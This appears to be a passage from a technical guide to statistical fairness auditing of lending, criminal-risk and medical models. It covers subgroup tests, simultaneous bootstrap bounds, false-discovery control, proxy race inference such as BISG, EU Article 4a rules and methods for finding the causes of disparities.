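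H₀: 0 ≤ ε ≤ ε₀ and H₁: ε > ε₀

An auditor can test whether a disparity exceeds the tolerance ε₀ by computing a one-sided lower confidence bound and declaring a violation only if the bound is above ε₀. The lender's measured gap in approval rates is 12 points, with a 95 percent lower bound of about 8.3 points. An auditor could therefore declare a violation with a 5-point tolerance but not with a 10-point tolerance.

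The right balance between false alarms and missed violations depends on what the auditor does with the result. A formal finding can lead to penalties or force a lender to withdraw a model, so Tang and colleagues limit the probability of falsely declaring a violation to 5 percent for every disparity within the tolerance. This probability is highest when the true disparity equals the tolerance, so they set the test's cutoff for that case. For smaller disparities, the probability falls toward zero as data accumulate. In early screening, an alert only prompts a closer look, so missing a serious disparity may do more harm than an unnecessary alert. For screening, Tang and colleagues accept more false alerts near the tolerance to catch more violations.

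The two screening tests split a subgroup's records into halves and pair people across them. The sums of the pairs provide evidence about the disparity, which the tests count only if it is clearly above the tolerance. The differences of the pairs provide a baseline that triggers an alert 5 percent of the time, whatever the disparity. With the settings in the paper's simulations, the more sensitive test raises an alert 12.6 percent of the time when the disparity exactly equals the tolerance.

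Differences between two halves of the same subgroup carry no information about how the subgroup compares with anyone else, so the baseline alerts are pure noise. The paper's large-sample formulas imply that an auditor would do better to run the formal test at a looser significance level of 12.6 percent. At that level, it would detect a disparity one standard error above the tolerance 44 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for the screening test, and would raise fewer false alerts for disparities within the tolerance. Screening needs different error control from a formal finding, and changing the significance level is enough to provide it.

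Tang and colleagues also applied their tests to predictive parity in COMPAS, where high-risk ratings are correct more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Their formal test put a 90 percent lower bound of 2.51 points on the gap, so it finds a violation at a tolerance of 1 point but not at 3 points. The bound is probably too high, because the method assumes that any error in the reference rate, here the one for white defendants, is negligible, even though the researchers estimated that rate from a limited number of people. Allowing for this uncertainty would lower the bound and could change the result for the 1-point tolerance.

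### Why the worst of many gaps is exaggerated

Tests of a single gap assume that the auditor chose the groups before seeing the results. Searching for the worst-treated subgroup breaks this assumption because it selects subgroups with large measured gaps, which are partly due to chance.

Suppose a perfectly fair lender refuses each creditworthy applicant with 20 percent probability, and an auditor divides 1,000 of them into 50 subgroups of 20. Each subgroup should have about 4 refusals. The chance that a particular subgroup has 8 or more is only 3 percent, but the chance that at least one of the 50 does is 80 percent. The auditor will therefore usually find a subgroup with a refusal rate at least double the true rate. If the auditor had chosen that subgroup in advance, 8 refusals would have been significant. Retesting the same model every month creates a similar problem, because each test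 is another chance for a false alarm.

The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 50 subgroups, each test uses a level of 0.1 percent instead of 5 percent, and a subgroup of 20 is flagged at 11 refusals instead of 8. The correction prevents most false alarms but also makes real disparities harder to detect. If that subgroup's true refusal rate were 35 percent, the auditor's chance of detecting the disparity would fall from 40 to 5 percent.

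Alternatively, the auditor can search a random half of the records and test the result on the other half. Suppose the auditor picks out women in B from the first half, and the lender refused 35 of the 100 in the second half. The auditor didn't use the second half to choose the subgroup, so an ordinary confidence interval, from about 26 to 44 percent, is valid. If a subgroup stood out only by luck, its refusal rate in the second half would probably be about 20 percent. If the auditor picks several subgroups to test, it has to correct only for those, however many it searched.

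Splitting the records leaves less data for each estimate. The margin for women in B grows from about 7 to 9 points, and a subgroup of 20 has about 10 people in each half. The auditor must also avoid returning to the first half for a new candidate whenever the second half gives a disappointing result, since repeated attempts would turn the confirmation sample into another search sample.

### Bounds for every subgroup at once

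Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, offer a method that uses all the records and still allows the auditor to examine any subgroup in a chosen collection. They define the disparity of a subgroup G as

ε(G) = E[L | G] − θ

where L is any measure of the model's performance on one person, E[L | G] is its average within the subgroup, and θ is a target. To test equal opportunity, the auditor keeps only creditworthy applicants, sets L to 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval, and uses the overall refusal rate as the target. Women in B then have a measured disparity of 0.35 − 0.20 = 0.15. With other choices of L and θ, the same definition covers nearly every group fairness criterion, including calibration.

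To find out how far the measured disparities could be from the true ones, Cherian and Candès use the bootstrap, which imitates fresh samples by drawing repeatedly from the existing records. In its simplest form, the procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a new sample of the same size at random from the audit records, putting each record back after drawing it. Some people will appear several times and others not at all.
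2. Recalculate the disparity of every subgroup and subtract its original value.
3. Record the largest of these differences across all subgroups.
4. Repeat hundreds of times and find the value t\* that 95 percent of the recorded maxima do not exceed.

Subtracting t\* from each measured disparity would give a lower bound on the true disparity. Since t\* allows for the largest error among all the subgroups, the bounds would all hold at once with 95 percent confidence. The resampling also accounts for overlap between subgroups, which the Bonferroni correction ignores.

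This simple version works poorly when some subgroups are small. Their rates vary so much between samples that they determine the maximum, and every large subgroup then gets the same excessive margin. If the collection is unlimited and contains arbitrarily small subgroups, the bootstrap cannot estimate t\* reliably. To keep tiny subgroups from dominating the maximum, Cherian and Candès multiply each difference by the subgroup's share of the original sample and by its share of the new sample. The lower bound becomes ε̂(G) − t\* / P(G)², where ε̂(G) is the measured disparity and P(G) is the subgroup's share of the records.

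The new bound is valid but nearly useless for most subgroups, because dividing by the square of the share inflates their margins. A subgroup with 4 percent of the records gets a margin 16 times as wide as one with 16 percent, although the usual formula for sampling error would only double it. To correct this, Cherian and Candès rescale the differences before taking the maximum. In the version they recommend for most audits, the lower bound is

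ε̂(G) − t\* × s(G) / P(G)², with s(G) = σ × max(P(G), p\*)^(3/2)

where σ is the standard deviation of L over everyone and p\* is a minimum share, 1 percent in their experiments. The auditor recalculates t\* after the rescaling. For subgroups above the minimum share, the formula simplifies to a margin of t\*σ / √P(G), which grows at the usual rate as the subgroup shrinks. Below it, the margin widens much faster. The very largest subgroups get slightly wider margins than before, a small price for useful bounds on the rest.

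An auditor can use an upper bound to certify that a subgroup's disparity is within a tolerance. (Tang and colleagues use "certification" for the opposite finding, that a disparity exceeds the tolerance.) If the tolerance is 5 points, the auditor certifies only the subgroups whose upper bounds are below 5 points. Subgroups with little data will rarely qualify, which is appropriate, since having too little data to detect a disparity should not count as evidence that the model is fair.

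The method's guarantee is exact only in the limit of large samples. In the simulations, bounds meant to hold simultaneously 90 percent of the time did so 81 to 87 percent of the time with 100 to 400 records, and 88 to 91 percent of the time with 1,600. The stated confidence is therefore likely to be optimistic for an auditor with a few hundred records. Computing time is less of a concern for moderate collections of groups. In the journal version, Cherian and Candès (2024) report that bounding 1,275 groups with 1,600 records took under 7 seconds on a 2020 laptop.

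### Flagging subgroups

Flagging a subgroup means declaring that its disparity exceeds the tolerance. Cherian and Candès argue that a false flag does less harm than a false certificate, which could end scrutiny of a model that treats people unfairly. They therefore limit the probability of making even one mistake when they certify, but when they flag they limit only the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged subgroups that were flagged wrongly.

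The flagging method first calculates a p-value for each subgroup, using the bootstrap to estimate how much its disparity varies. It then applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and sets a more lenient cutoff for each successive rank. In the lender example, the auditor tests creditworthy applicants in eight subgroups (A, B, men, women and the four combinations) with a tolerance of 5 points. To keep the false discovery rate at 10 percent, the cutoffs are 10/8 = 1.25 percent for the smallest p-value, 2.5 percent for the next, and so on. Women in B have a p-value of about 0.03 percent and men in A about 0.9 percent, so the auditor flags both. The other six subgroups have refusal rates at or below the average, and their p-values are far above their cutoffs.

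Cherian and Candès prove that the procedure works in large samples when L takes only two values, even if the subgroups overlap. The proof assumes that the target is known in advance, but auditors usually estimate it from the same records. Cherian and Candès also ran 1,000 trials on California census data, with several sample sizes and both known and estimated targets. With the false discovery rate limited to 10 percent, the actual rate never rose above 4.5 percent, mainly because few subgroups had disparities exactly at the tolerance.

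They then audited COMPAS, using records of 6,781 defendants and 58 subgroups defined by race, sex and age (the paper also gives the number as 48). They looked for false positive rates more than 5 points above the average and set the false discovery rate at 10 percent. Among Black defendants, the flagged subgroups were mostly young. But the audit also flagged nearly every other subgroup under 25, so the problem affects young defendants more generally, which an audit that compared only races would have missed.

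When Cherian and Candès audited the same data for predictive parity, however, they found with 90 percent confidence that high-risk ratings were correct at least 1.87 percentage points more often for Black defendants than for white ones. The audit also flagged women, women under 25 and white women under 25, because high-risk ratings for them were correct at least 5 percentage points less often than average. These groups are nested, and white women under 25 may account for much of the disparity in the two larger groups, so an auditor should not count the flags as three independent problems.

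The 10 percent limit applies to the list of flags as a whole. If an auditor reports only the most dramatic disparity on the list, the chance that this flag is wrong could be much higher. A journalist or regulator making an accusation about one subgroup needs a confidence bound that accounts for the search across subgroups, or a test on fresh records.

The harm from a false flag also depends on its consequences, so Tang and colleagues guard against false declarations in formal audits. To measure the trade-off between finding violations and avoiding false flags, they simulated 26 separate subgroups of about 38 people each and applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to their tests. When every subgroup was exactly at the tolerated disparity, the formal test wrongly flagged at least one subgroup in 5 percent of runs, while the more sensitive screening test did so in 90 percent. When half of the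 subgroups had twice the tolerated disparity, the screening test found 58 percent of these violations and the formal test found 19 percent. On average, 16 percent of the screening test's flags were false, compared with 4 percent of the formal test's.

### Borrowing strength across subgroups

A regression model can improve the estimate for a small subgroup by using records from related subgroups, whereas tests and corrections only limit what an auditor claims about the subgroup. Suppose the lender refused 7 of 20 creditworthy women over 60 in B, a rate of 35 percent, while the model predicts 25 percent from the pattern among other women, other members of B and other people over 60. If that prediction is as reliable as another 20 records would be, the combined estimate is 30 percent. It will usually be closer to the truth than the raw rate because a few unusual cases affect it less.

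*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) applies this idea to fairness audits and provides confidence intervals for its estimates. On two public datasets and several partly simulated ones, these estimates were considerably more accurate than rates computed separately for each subgroup, especially for small subgroups.

The accuracy depends on whether the related subgroups are a good guide. In the lender's case, a simple model might add one effect for group and another for sex. But A, B, men and women all have refusal rates of 20 percent, so both effects would be zero. The model would predict 20 percent for women in B and hide the disparity the auditor is looking for. *A structured regression approach* uses goodness-of-fit tests to choose which factors and combinations to include in the model. Here the simple model predicts 40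 refusals among women in B, far from the actual 70, so a test would reject it and the auditor would add a term for the combination of group and sex.

In a subgroup of 20, however, a goodness-of-fit test has little more power than any other test. The model pulls a small subgroup's estimate toward those of its neighbours, so an unusually mistreated subgroup could look normal and the test could miss it. An auditor should report the raw counts beside the regression estimate so that readers can see how much of the result comes from the subgroup's own members.

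### Groups too small to test

Some groups will remain too small for any of these methods. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues that this shortage of data is a moral problem as well as a statistical one, and proposes three requirements for any measure of fairness.

Their first requirement, minimal justice, is that a measure must not apply a lower standard to some groups than to others, particularly those that already face injustice. Weighting a disparity by the group's size fails this requirement, as earlier critics objected. Himmelreich and colleagues add that disadvantaged people are often underrepresented in datasets, so a group can look small in the data without being small in the population. The weighting then reduces protection for people whom the data collectors already overlooked.

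A measure should also be consistent with the idea of fairness behind it. If fairness means equality, the measure should not allow severe discrimination just because it affects few people. Finally, a measure should not reward developers for bad behaviour, such as avoiding data collection. Suppose a model is right about 15 percent of one group and 85 percent of people overall. If the group makes up 1 percent of the records, its size-weighted disparity is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007. If the developer collects more data and the group's share rises to 20 percent with the same gap, the disparity becomes 0.14. The model would then probably fail an audit it had passed before, even though it is no worse.

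Himmelreich and colleagues illustrate how a measure could meet these requirements with two tests that use a minimum level of performance c for every group. An optimist assumes the model is fair and fails it only if some group's performance is significantly below c. A pessimist assumes it is unfair and passes it only if every group's performance is significantly above c. Both use a confidence interval with a margin of 1.64 standard errors.

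Suppose the lender must approve at least 75 percent of creditworthy applicants in every group. It approves 65 percent of the 200 creditworthy women in B, with an interval from 59 to 71 percent. The whole interval is below 75 percent, so the lender fails both tests. If B had only 20 such women and the lender approved 13, the interval would run from 48 to 82 percent. Because that interval includes 75 percent, the optimist would find no violation in this group, but the pessimist would still fail the lender.

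The choice between the tests determines who is worse off when data are missing. Under the optimist's test, it is people in small groups, because a developer can avoid a bad result by not collecting their data. Himmelreich and colleagues acknowledge this drawback. When they trained models on growing portions of standard datasets, the optimist's measure tended to rise, and they take this as a sign that the measure does not discourage data collection in practice. But more training data also made the models more accurate, so the experiment is weak evidence about a developer whose model is already trained and who can only lose by collecting more audit records.

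The pessimist's test puts the burden on the developer, and could make approval impossible for any model that serves very small groups. Even if a model made no mistakes about a group, the group would need 28 members for a Bayesian interval with a flat prior to establish that performance was above 90 percent. The simple formula of Himmelreich and colleagues gives a margin of zero when there are no mistakes, so even a group with one member would pass. An auditor who adopts the pessimist's test should therefore use an interval designed for small samples.

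Both tests also replace equality with sufficiency, the idea that everyone should have enough. A lender that approved 98 percent of creditworthy applicants in group A and 80 percent in group B could meet a 75 percent minimum in both groups despite the 18-point gap. This standard is better suited to a medical test that must work adequately for every patient than to competition for a limited number of jobs, where one group's advantage comes at another's expense.

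The strongest part of the argument, which does not depend on sufficiency, is that an auditor can apply the same standard to every group and still admit that some groups have too little data for a conclusion. The audit should list these groups as untested, with their counts, instead of leaving them out for falling below a size cutoff or reporting that they passed. For high-stakes decisions, the developer should have to justify using the model on people for whom nobody has shown that it works. Collecting more data would often help, but because of privacy, Himmelreich and colleagues do not demand it in every case.

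## Auditing when group membership is not recorded

Collecting more records does not help if none of them include race. Most US lenders are in this position. According to Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, federal rules as of March 2026 generally barred lenders from asking about race or ethnicity, except in mortgage lending, where a separate law requires the question. These rules are meant to prevent discrimination, but they also make it harder to detect. Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, point out that privacy law has a similar effect in healthcare, and that some organisations never collected the data because they saw no need for it.

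European law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 4a*). The EU's AI Act originally let only providers, the companies that supply AI systems, use such data to find and correct bias, and only for high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved this exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers, the organisations that use a system, and to AI systems that are not high-risk. A bank that buys a credit model can therefore rely on the exception too.

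To rely on Article 4a, the bank must show that it could not detect and correct bias using other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. It must pseudonymise the records, limit and document access, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. No other party may receive or access the data, which is a serious obstacle for outside auditors. The article permits deployers to look for bias but does not oblige them to. Providers of high-risk systems will have to look for bias, but only from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

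### Inferring race from surname and address

Without recorded race, US auditors often estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). The method starts with the racial mix of people who share the applicant's surname, which comes from census tables, and updates it with the applicant's address by Bayes' rule:

P(r | s, a) = P(r | s) × P(a | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(a | r′)

Here r is a race, s is a surname, a is an area, and the sum runs over all races. P(a | r) is the share of all people of race r who live in area a, not the share of the area's residents who are of race r.

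Suppose there are only two races, and 30 percent of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 70 percent white. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to 4 in every 10,000 Black people in the country and 1 in every 10,000 white people. Multiplying each surname share by the matching neighbourhood rate gives 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, so the probability that the applicant is Black is 1.2 / 1.9, or 63 percent. A later version, BIFSG, adds the first name. If the applicant's first name is twice as common among Black people as among white people, the probability rises to 2.4 / 3.1, or 77 percent.

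Multiplying the probabilities in this way assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. Relatives who share a surname and live near each other violate this assumption.

US regulators relied on such estimates in car-loan cases that began in 2013, when they ordered Ally Bank to pay $80 million over discriminatory pricing. Critics, including Republican staff in Congress, called the method junk science. Insurance regulators in Colorado and New York are now considering similar tests.

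### How wrong labels distort a disparity

A simpler lender than the one in the running example has 1,000 applicants in each group and approves 50 percent of A and 30 percent of B. An auditor infers each applicant's group and is right 80 percent of the time, with random errors. The people labelled A are 800 members of A, of whom 400 got loans, and 200 members of B, of whom 60 did, so their approval rate is 46 percent. The same calculation gives 34 percent for the people labelled B. The measured gap is therefore 12 points instead of 20.

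In general, random labelling errors multiply the true gap by a + b − 1, where a and b are the shares of people labelled A and B who really belong to those groups. Here the factor is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The measured gap shrinks much more when one group is a small minority. If B made up only 10 percent of applicants, the same labelling accuracy would mislabel so many members of A as B that only 31 percent of the people labelled B would belong to B, and the measured gap would be 5.6 points.

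Labels of this quality could also change the result for the original lender. Its approval rates of 56 and 44 percent would appear to be 53.6 and 46.4 percent, and its impact ratio would rise from 0.786 to 0.866, above the four-fifths threshold.

An auditor who knew the errors were random could divide the measured gap by 0.6. But errors in inferred race are rarely random, because the address that determines the label is also related to income and credit. Suppose the simpler lender's applicants live in two neighbourhoods. The north has 800 members of A and 200 of B, and the south has the reverse. The auditor labels everyone in the north A and everyone in the south B, which is again right 80 percent of the time. The lender now looks only at the neighbourhood, and approves 56.7 percent of applicants in the north and 23.3 percent in the south. The true approval rates are still 50 percent for A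 and 30 percent for B, but the measured gap is 33 points. The members of B whom the auditor mislabels all live in the north, so they get loans far more often than the rest of B.

### Labels or probabilities

The auditor in these examples used a thresholded estimate, which assigns each person to a single group if their probability of belonging to it passes a cutoff. A weighted estimate instead splits each person between the groups, so an applicant in the north counts as 0.8 of a person in A and 0.2 of a person in B. The following figures compare the two estimates when approval depends only on an applicant's group and when it depends only on the neighbourhood.

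| Approval depends on | True gap | Thresholded estimate | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group only | 20 points | 12 points | 7.2 points |
| Neighbourhood only | 20 points | 33.3 points | 20 points |

The weighted estimate is exact in the second case because group membership makes no difference within a neighbourhood. If the lender also favours A within each neighbourhood, as it would if it discriminated directly against B, the weighted estimate misses part of the gap. If the lender favours B within each neighbourhood, the weighted estimate overstates the gap. Averaging the two estimates does not fix this, because both are too low in the first case.

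According to Xin and colleagues, a 2019 paper by Chen and colleagues worked out when each estimate is too high or too low. The 2019 paper also found that thresholded results depend heavily on the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.9, the auditor of the two neighbourhoods would have nobody left to compare. Studies that checked BISG against better race data disagree about the direction of the error. Two mortgage studies, from 2014 and 2018, found that it exaggerated disparities, while a 2024 study of loan approvals found that it understated them.

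### A test on car insurance

Xin and colleagues tested inferred race in the kind of regression that regulators use. They used North Carolina's voter records, which contain names, addresses and self-reported race. They assigned each of about 1.85 million voters in 100 ZIP codes the average monthly car insurance premium for their ZIP code, age group and sex. All the premiums were for a driver with a clean record, good credit and a 2017 Honda Accord. They then used BIFSG to label each voter with their most probable race.

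Overall, 81 percent of the labels were right. Of the voters labelled Black, 74 percent had reported being Black. But the method labelled only 65 percent of Black voters as Black and 32 percent as white.

The researchers measured how much more each group paid than white voters, first with self-reported race and then with inferred race. To isolate the effect of mixing groups, they also replaced each voter's premium with the average for that voter's true group and compared these averages across the inferred labels.

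| Extra premium compared with white voters, dollars a month | Self-reported race | Mixing alone | Inferred race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |
| Other | 2.53 | 1.33 | 2.93 |

Mixing alone would have reduced the measured disparity for Black voters by 36 percent. The actual regression on inferred race exaggerated the disparity by 29 percent, so errors that were correlated with premiums more than offset the reduction. After controlling for age, sex and each ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment, the disparity for Black voters was still larger with inferred race ($2.27) than with self-reported race ($1.74), although the two methods gave nearly the same results for Asian and Hispanic voters.

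The labelling errors varied by ZIP code. For every 100 Black voters a ZIP code had beyond the number expected from the overall average mix, about 122 more people were labelled Black. After the researchers adjusted for racial mix and economic conditions, the remaining labelling errors were still correlated with unexplained differences in premiums.

The study probably overstates how much inferred race would inflate a disparity in lending. Everyone of the same age and sex in a ZIP code had the same premium, so where people lived accounted for most of the racial differences, as in the neighbourhood-only example. A lender that also examines each applicant's debts and income would fall between the two examples. The researchers also prove that mislabelling always reduces the variation between groups, but the proof requires equal numbers of errors in each direction. In their data, 140,072 Black voters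 were labelled white and 82,036 white voters were labelled Black. Their advice to treat a proxy-based test as a diagnostic tool rather than a definitive measure of discrimination does not depend on that proof.

### Parity on a proxy is not parity

A finding of no disparity between inferred groups is also unreliable. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) proves with a counterexample that a model can satisfy demographic parity exactly for inferred groups but violate it for the true ones. In a lending version of the example, groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants. The auditor mislabels 200 members of A as B and labels everyone else correctly, so 90 percent of the labels are right.

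| Inferred group | Members of A approved | Members of B approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 of 800 | none present | 50% |
| B | 200 of 200 | 400 of 1,000 | 50% |

The lender approved 60 percent of A and only 40 percent of B, but the inferred groups have identical approval rates because the 200 members of A mislabelled as B all got loans. The same paper shows that a correction designed for the true groups can fail when a developer applies it to inferred ones.

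### Bounds from separate datasets

An auditor can calculate the range of disparities that the available data allow, rather than a single estimate. *Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) describes a bank that knows its applicants' savings and occupations but not their ethnicity, and a census that records occupation and ethnicity but not savings. Many combined datasets would be consistent with both sources. The auditor calculates the disparity in each one and reports the lowest and highest.

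In the example of the two neighbourhoods, suppose the auditor knows each neighbourhood's mix of A and B, and knows that the lender approved 460 of 1,000 applicants in the north and 340 of 1,000 in the south. At one extreme, the lender approved none of the 200 members of B in the north and all 200 members of A in the south, which gives A 660 approvals and B 140. At the other extreme, A has 260 approvals and B has 540. The true gap could therefore be anywhere from 52 points in A's favour to 28 points in B's favour. If the north were 98 percent A and the south 98 percent B, and the lender's true approval rate for each group were unchanged, the range would shrink to between 15 and 23 points in A's favour. Bounds are therefore most useful when the proxy predicts group membership very accurately.

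Ramineni and colleagues simulated 25,000 audits with three yes-or-no variables, and their bounds contained the true value every time. They also suggest using the average of the possible values as an estimate. When this estimate was used for the gap between approval rates, its errors averaged close to zero but had a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, so it is unreliable for any one lender. The bounds also depend on census data matching the people who apply for loans, who may differ from the general population.

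### Correcting the estimate with surnames

An auditor willing to make a further assumption can get a single figure. BIRDiE, a method McCartan and colleagues published in 2025, compares people with different surnames in the same place. According to Xin and colleagues, it assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race, location and other recorded characteristics.

Suppose that in one neighbourhood, applicants with certain surnames have an 80 percent chance of belonging to A, and the lender approves 46 percent of them. Applicants with other surnames have a 20 percent chance, and the lender approves 34 percent. If α and β are the approval rates for A and B, then

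0.8α + 0.2β = 46 and 0.2α + 0.8β = 34

The solution is α = 50 and β = 30, so the gap is 20 points. Thresholding the same figures would give an estimated gap of 12 points. BIRDiE uses a statistical model to apply this reasoning to many surnames and places at once.

The assumption is more plausible than the one behind the weighted estimate, which requires race itself to make no difference once surname and address are known. But it can still fail if a loan officer reacts to the surname rather than to the applicant's race, or if surnames distinguish richer and poorer communities within one racial category. The auditor cannot fully test the assumption without the missing race data.

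### Guarantees from proxy groups

Bharti and colleagues offer a guarantee for multicalibration that requires no assumption about the pattern of errors. The auditor needs the model's scores, the true outcomes, a proxy for each group and the share of people whom the proxy places wrongly, e. Someone with access to real group data must supply this last figure. The calibration error for the true group is then at most

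calibration error for the proxy group + min(e, √(e × MSE))

where MSE is the model's mean squared error. The first term in the minimum follows from the fact that the true and proxy groups differ only in the misplaced people, each of whom can change the result by at most 1 divided by the number of people in the data. If a proxy misplaces 4 percent of people, the MSE is 0.16 and the proxy group's calibration error is 0.02, the true error cannot exceed 0.06.

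The researchers tested this on California census records and on 127,118 chest X-rays. They calculated each model's worst-case error across all groups, then recalibrated the model on the proxy groups and calculated the error again.

| Prediction | Missing attributes | Guarantee before | Guarantee after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Race | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Public health insurance | Sex | 0.25 | 0.09 |
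| Fluid around the lungs | Race and sex | 0.42 | 0.13 |

The proxy for white women misclassified 12.2 percent of people in the income data. These errors probably account for most of the remaining 0.13, and recalibrating the model cannot remove their contribution.

The guarantee weights errors by group size, so the weighted error for a group with 3 percent of the population cannot exceed 0.03, and a figure of 0.13 is uninformative for that group. The proxy's error rate can mislead in the same way, since a proxy that placed nobody in that group would be wrong about only 3 percent of people.

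Xin and colleagues suggest avoiding proxies where possible by having a trusted third party hold the demographic data, link it to the company's decisions and return only the results. A European lender relying on Article 4a could not send its own race records to such a third party, because the article bans access by other parties.

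## Finding what causes a disparity

After confirming a gap, using recorded or inferred group membership, an auditor needs to find its cause, because the remedy depends on it. More data may help if the model was trained on too few members of B, but it won't help if the model was trained to predict the wrong outcome. Six causes are common, and several can contribute to the same gap.

| Possible cause | Test |
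|---|---|
| The groups contain different mixes of applicants | Match the groups on a recorded trait, such as income, and measure the gap again |
| The same features predict the outcome differently in each group | Check whether adding group membership to the inputs improves predictions |
| The developer had too little data on one group | Retrain with more or fewer of that group's records and see whether its error rate changes |
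| The records leave out some people selectively | Find out how people entered the records, and get outcomes for a random sample of those left out |
| The model predicts the wrong outcome | Compare the scores with another measure of what the decision is meant to achieve |
| A feature stands in for the protected attribute | Check whether the feature still predicts the outcome within each group |

### Different mixes of applicants

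In the earlier income example, the lender approves 30 percent of low-income and 70 percent of high-income applicants in both groups, but 35 percent of A and 65 percent of B have low incomes. To measure how much this difference matters, the auditor reweights B to match A's mix of incomes. Each high-income applicant in B counts as 65/35 = 1.86 people, and each low-income applicant as 35/65 = 0.54. B's approval rate becomes

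0.65 × 70% + 0.35 × 30% = 56%

This equals A's rate, so reweighting removes the whole 12-point gap.

The gap may still be unfair, because the calculation takes the difference in incomes as given. If local employers pay members of B less for the same work, the lender's rule passes that discrimination on to borrowers. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, raise a similar objection to equal opportunity. Employers who discriminate against disabled people make it harder for them to repay loans, and an auditor who compares only people who repay will miss that injustice. Even after explaining the gap, the auditor should ask whether the lender could use a method that predicts repayment equally well and excludes fewer members of B.

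Medical audits face the same difficulty. *FairLogue* (Souligne and Subbian, 2026) examined a model that predicts glaucoma surgery from US health records. Across combinations of race and gender, true positive rates differed by up to 33 percentage points and selection rates by up to 20. Once the researchers held patients' other recorded characteristics fixed, the gaps looked consistent with chance. They advise caution because race and gender were only weakly associated with the outcome in these data. More generally, health records partly reflect who has had access to care, so holding recorded characteristics fixed can hide the effects of unequal access.

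### Why the best possible model can perform unequally

Pfohl and colleagues use causal graphs to work out which gaps an auditor should expect even from an excellent model. An arrow from income to repayment, for example, means that income affects repayment. A two-headed arrow means that some unrecorded factor differs between groups and affects the inputs or the outcome, rather than that group membership is itself a cause. There are four basic patterns, which can occur together in real data.

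| Pattern | What differs between groups | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of inputs | B has lower incomes, but people with the same income repay equally often |
| Outcome shift | The outcome rate among people with the same inputs | Incomes match, but B repays less often at each income because its jobs are less secure |
| Label shift | The base rate | A disease is more common in B but causes the same symptoms in both groups |
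| Presentation shift | The inputs among people with the same outcome | The disease is equally common in both groups but causes different symptoms in B |

The inputs affect the outcome in the first two patterns, while the outcome affects the inputs in the last two, as a disease affects a patient's symptoms. Pfohl and colleagues show that none of the patterns guarantees equal performance across groups, even for a model that makes the best possible predictions.

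The lender example illustrates this under covariate shift. Suppose five in six high-income applicants and one in six low-income applicants would repay, regardless of group. The groups' income mixes then give base rates of 60 percent in A and 40 percent in B. The best model that uses only income, with a threshold of one half, approves all high-income applicants and refuses the rest. Its true positive rate is 90 percent in A but 73 percent in B, because a larger share of B's creditworthy applicants have low incomes. Its false positive rate is 27 percent in A and 10 percent in B. The model violates equalized odds, although no other model could predict repayment better from income.

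Unequal error rates are therefore weak evidence that a developer built a model badly. They can still matter to the people refused credit, and a developer may be able to reduce the disparity by finding inputs that identify creditworthy people with low incomes.

### What weighted evaluation controls for

To test whether such a difference in the population accounts for a gap, Pfohl and colleagues compare each group with a weighted version of the whole population. The auditor chooses a control variable V, such as income, and weights each person by the probability that someone with their value of V belongs to the group. For group B, the test statistic is

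T = E[m | G = B] − Σ wᵢmᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = P(G = B | V = vᵢ)

where m is the result of interest, such as 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, and the sums cover everyone in the data. In the lender's case, high-income applicants get a weight of 0.35 and low-income applicants 0.65. The weighted approval rate is 0.35 × 70% + 0.65 × 30% = 44%, the same as B's actual rate, so T is zero. These weights can never exceed 1. Reweighting one group to look like another, by contrast, can give a few unusual people enormous weights and make the estimate unstable.

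The right control variable depends on the pattern. Matching on the inputs accounts for the gap under covariate shift, and matching on the true outcome accounts for it under label shift if the model does not use group membership. If the model makes the best possible predictions for each group, matching on its scores works in all four patterns, which amounts to a test of sufficiency.

If a model does not use group membership, a performance gap that remains after matching on all the inputs suggests that the relation between inputs and outcome differs by group. The auditor can check this by training one model with group membership as an input and one without it, then comparing their predictions on records not used in training. Pfohl and colleagues ran both tests on California census data. In predicting public health insurance among people with low incomes, adding race and ethnicity improved predictions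 for nearly every group, and matching on the inputs generally did not explain the performance gaps. In predicting incomes above $50,000, adding race and ethnicity helped less, and matching explained more of the gaps. The relation between inputs and outcome therefore seems to vary by race and ethnicity more for insurance than for income.

A value of T near zero does not show that the model is good. If the lender approved only low-income applicants, its decisions would be terrible, but matching on income would still remove the gap between A and B. Weighted evaluation cannot distinguish gaps that even the best model would have from gaps caused by a poor fit.

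The auditor also learns little from matching when the inputs nearly identify each person's group. Few members of A then resemble any member of B, and the difference in inputs appears to account for every gap.

### Splitting a gap into parts

Matching on income explained the lender's entire gap, but often it will explain only part. Economists' standard method for splitting such gaps, named after Oaxaca and Blinder, dates from two 1973 papers. It separates the part due to differences in people's characteristics from the part due to differences in outcomes between people with the same characteristics.

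Suppose the lender approved only 60 percent of high-income applicants in B, instead of 70. B's overall approval rate would fall to 40.5 percent, and the gap would grow to 15.5 points. If B had A's approval rate at each income level, its overall rate would be 44 percent. The difference in income mix therefore accounts for 12 points of the gap (56 − 44), and unequal approval at the same income accounts for the other 3.5 (44 − 40.5).

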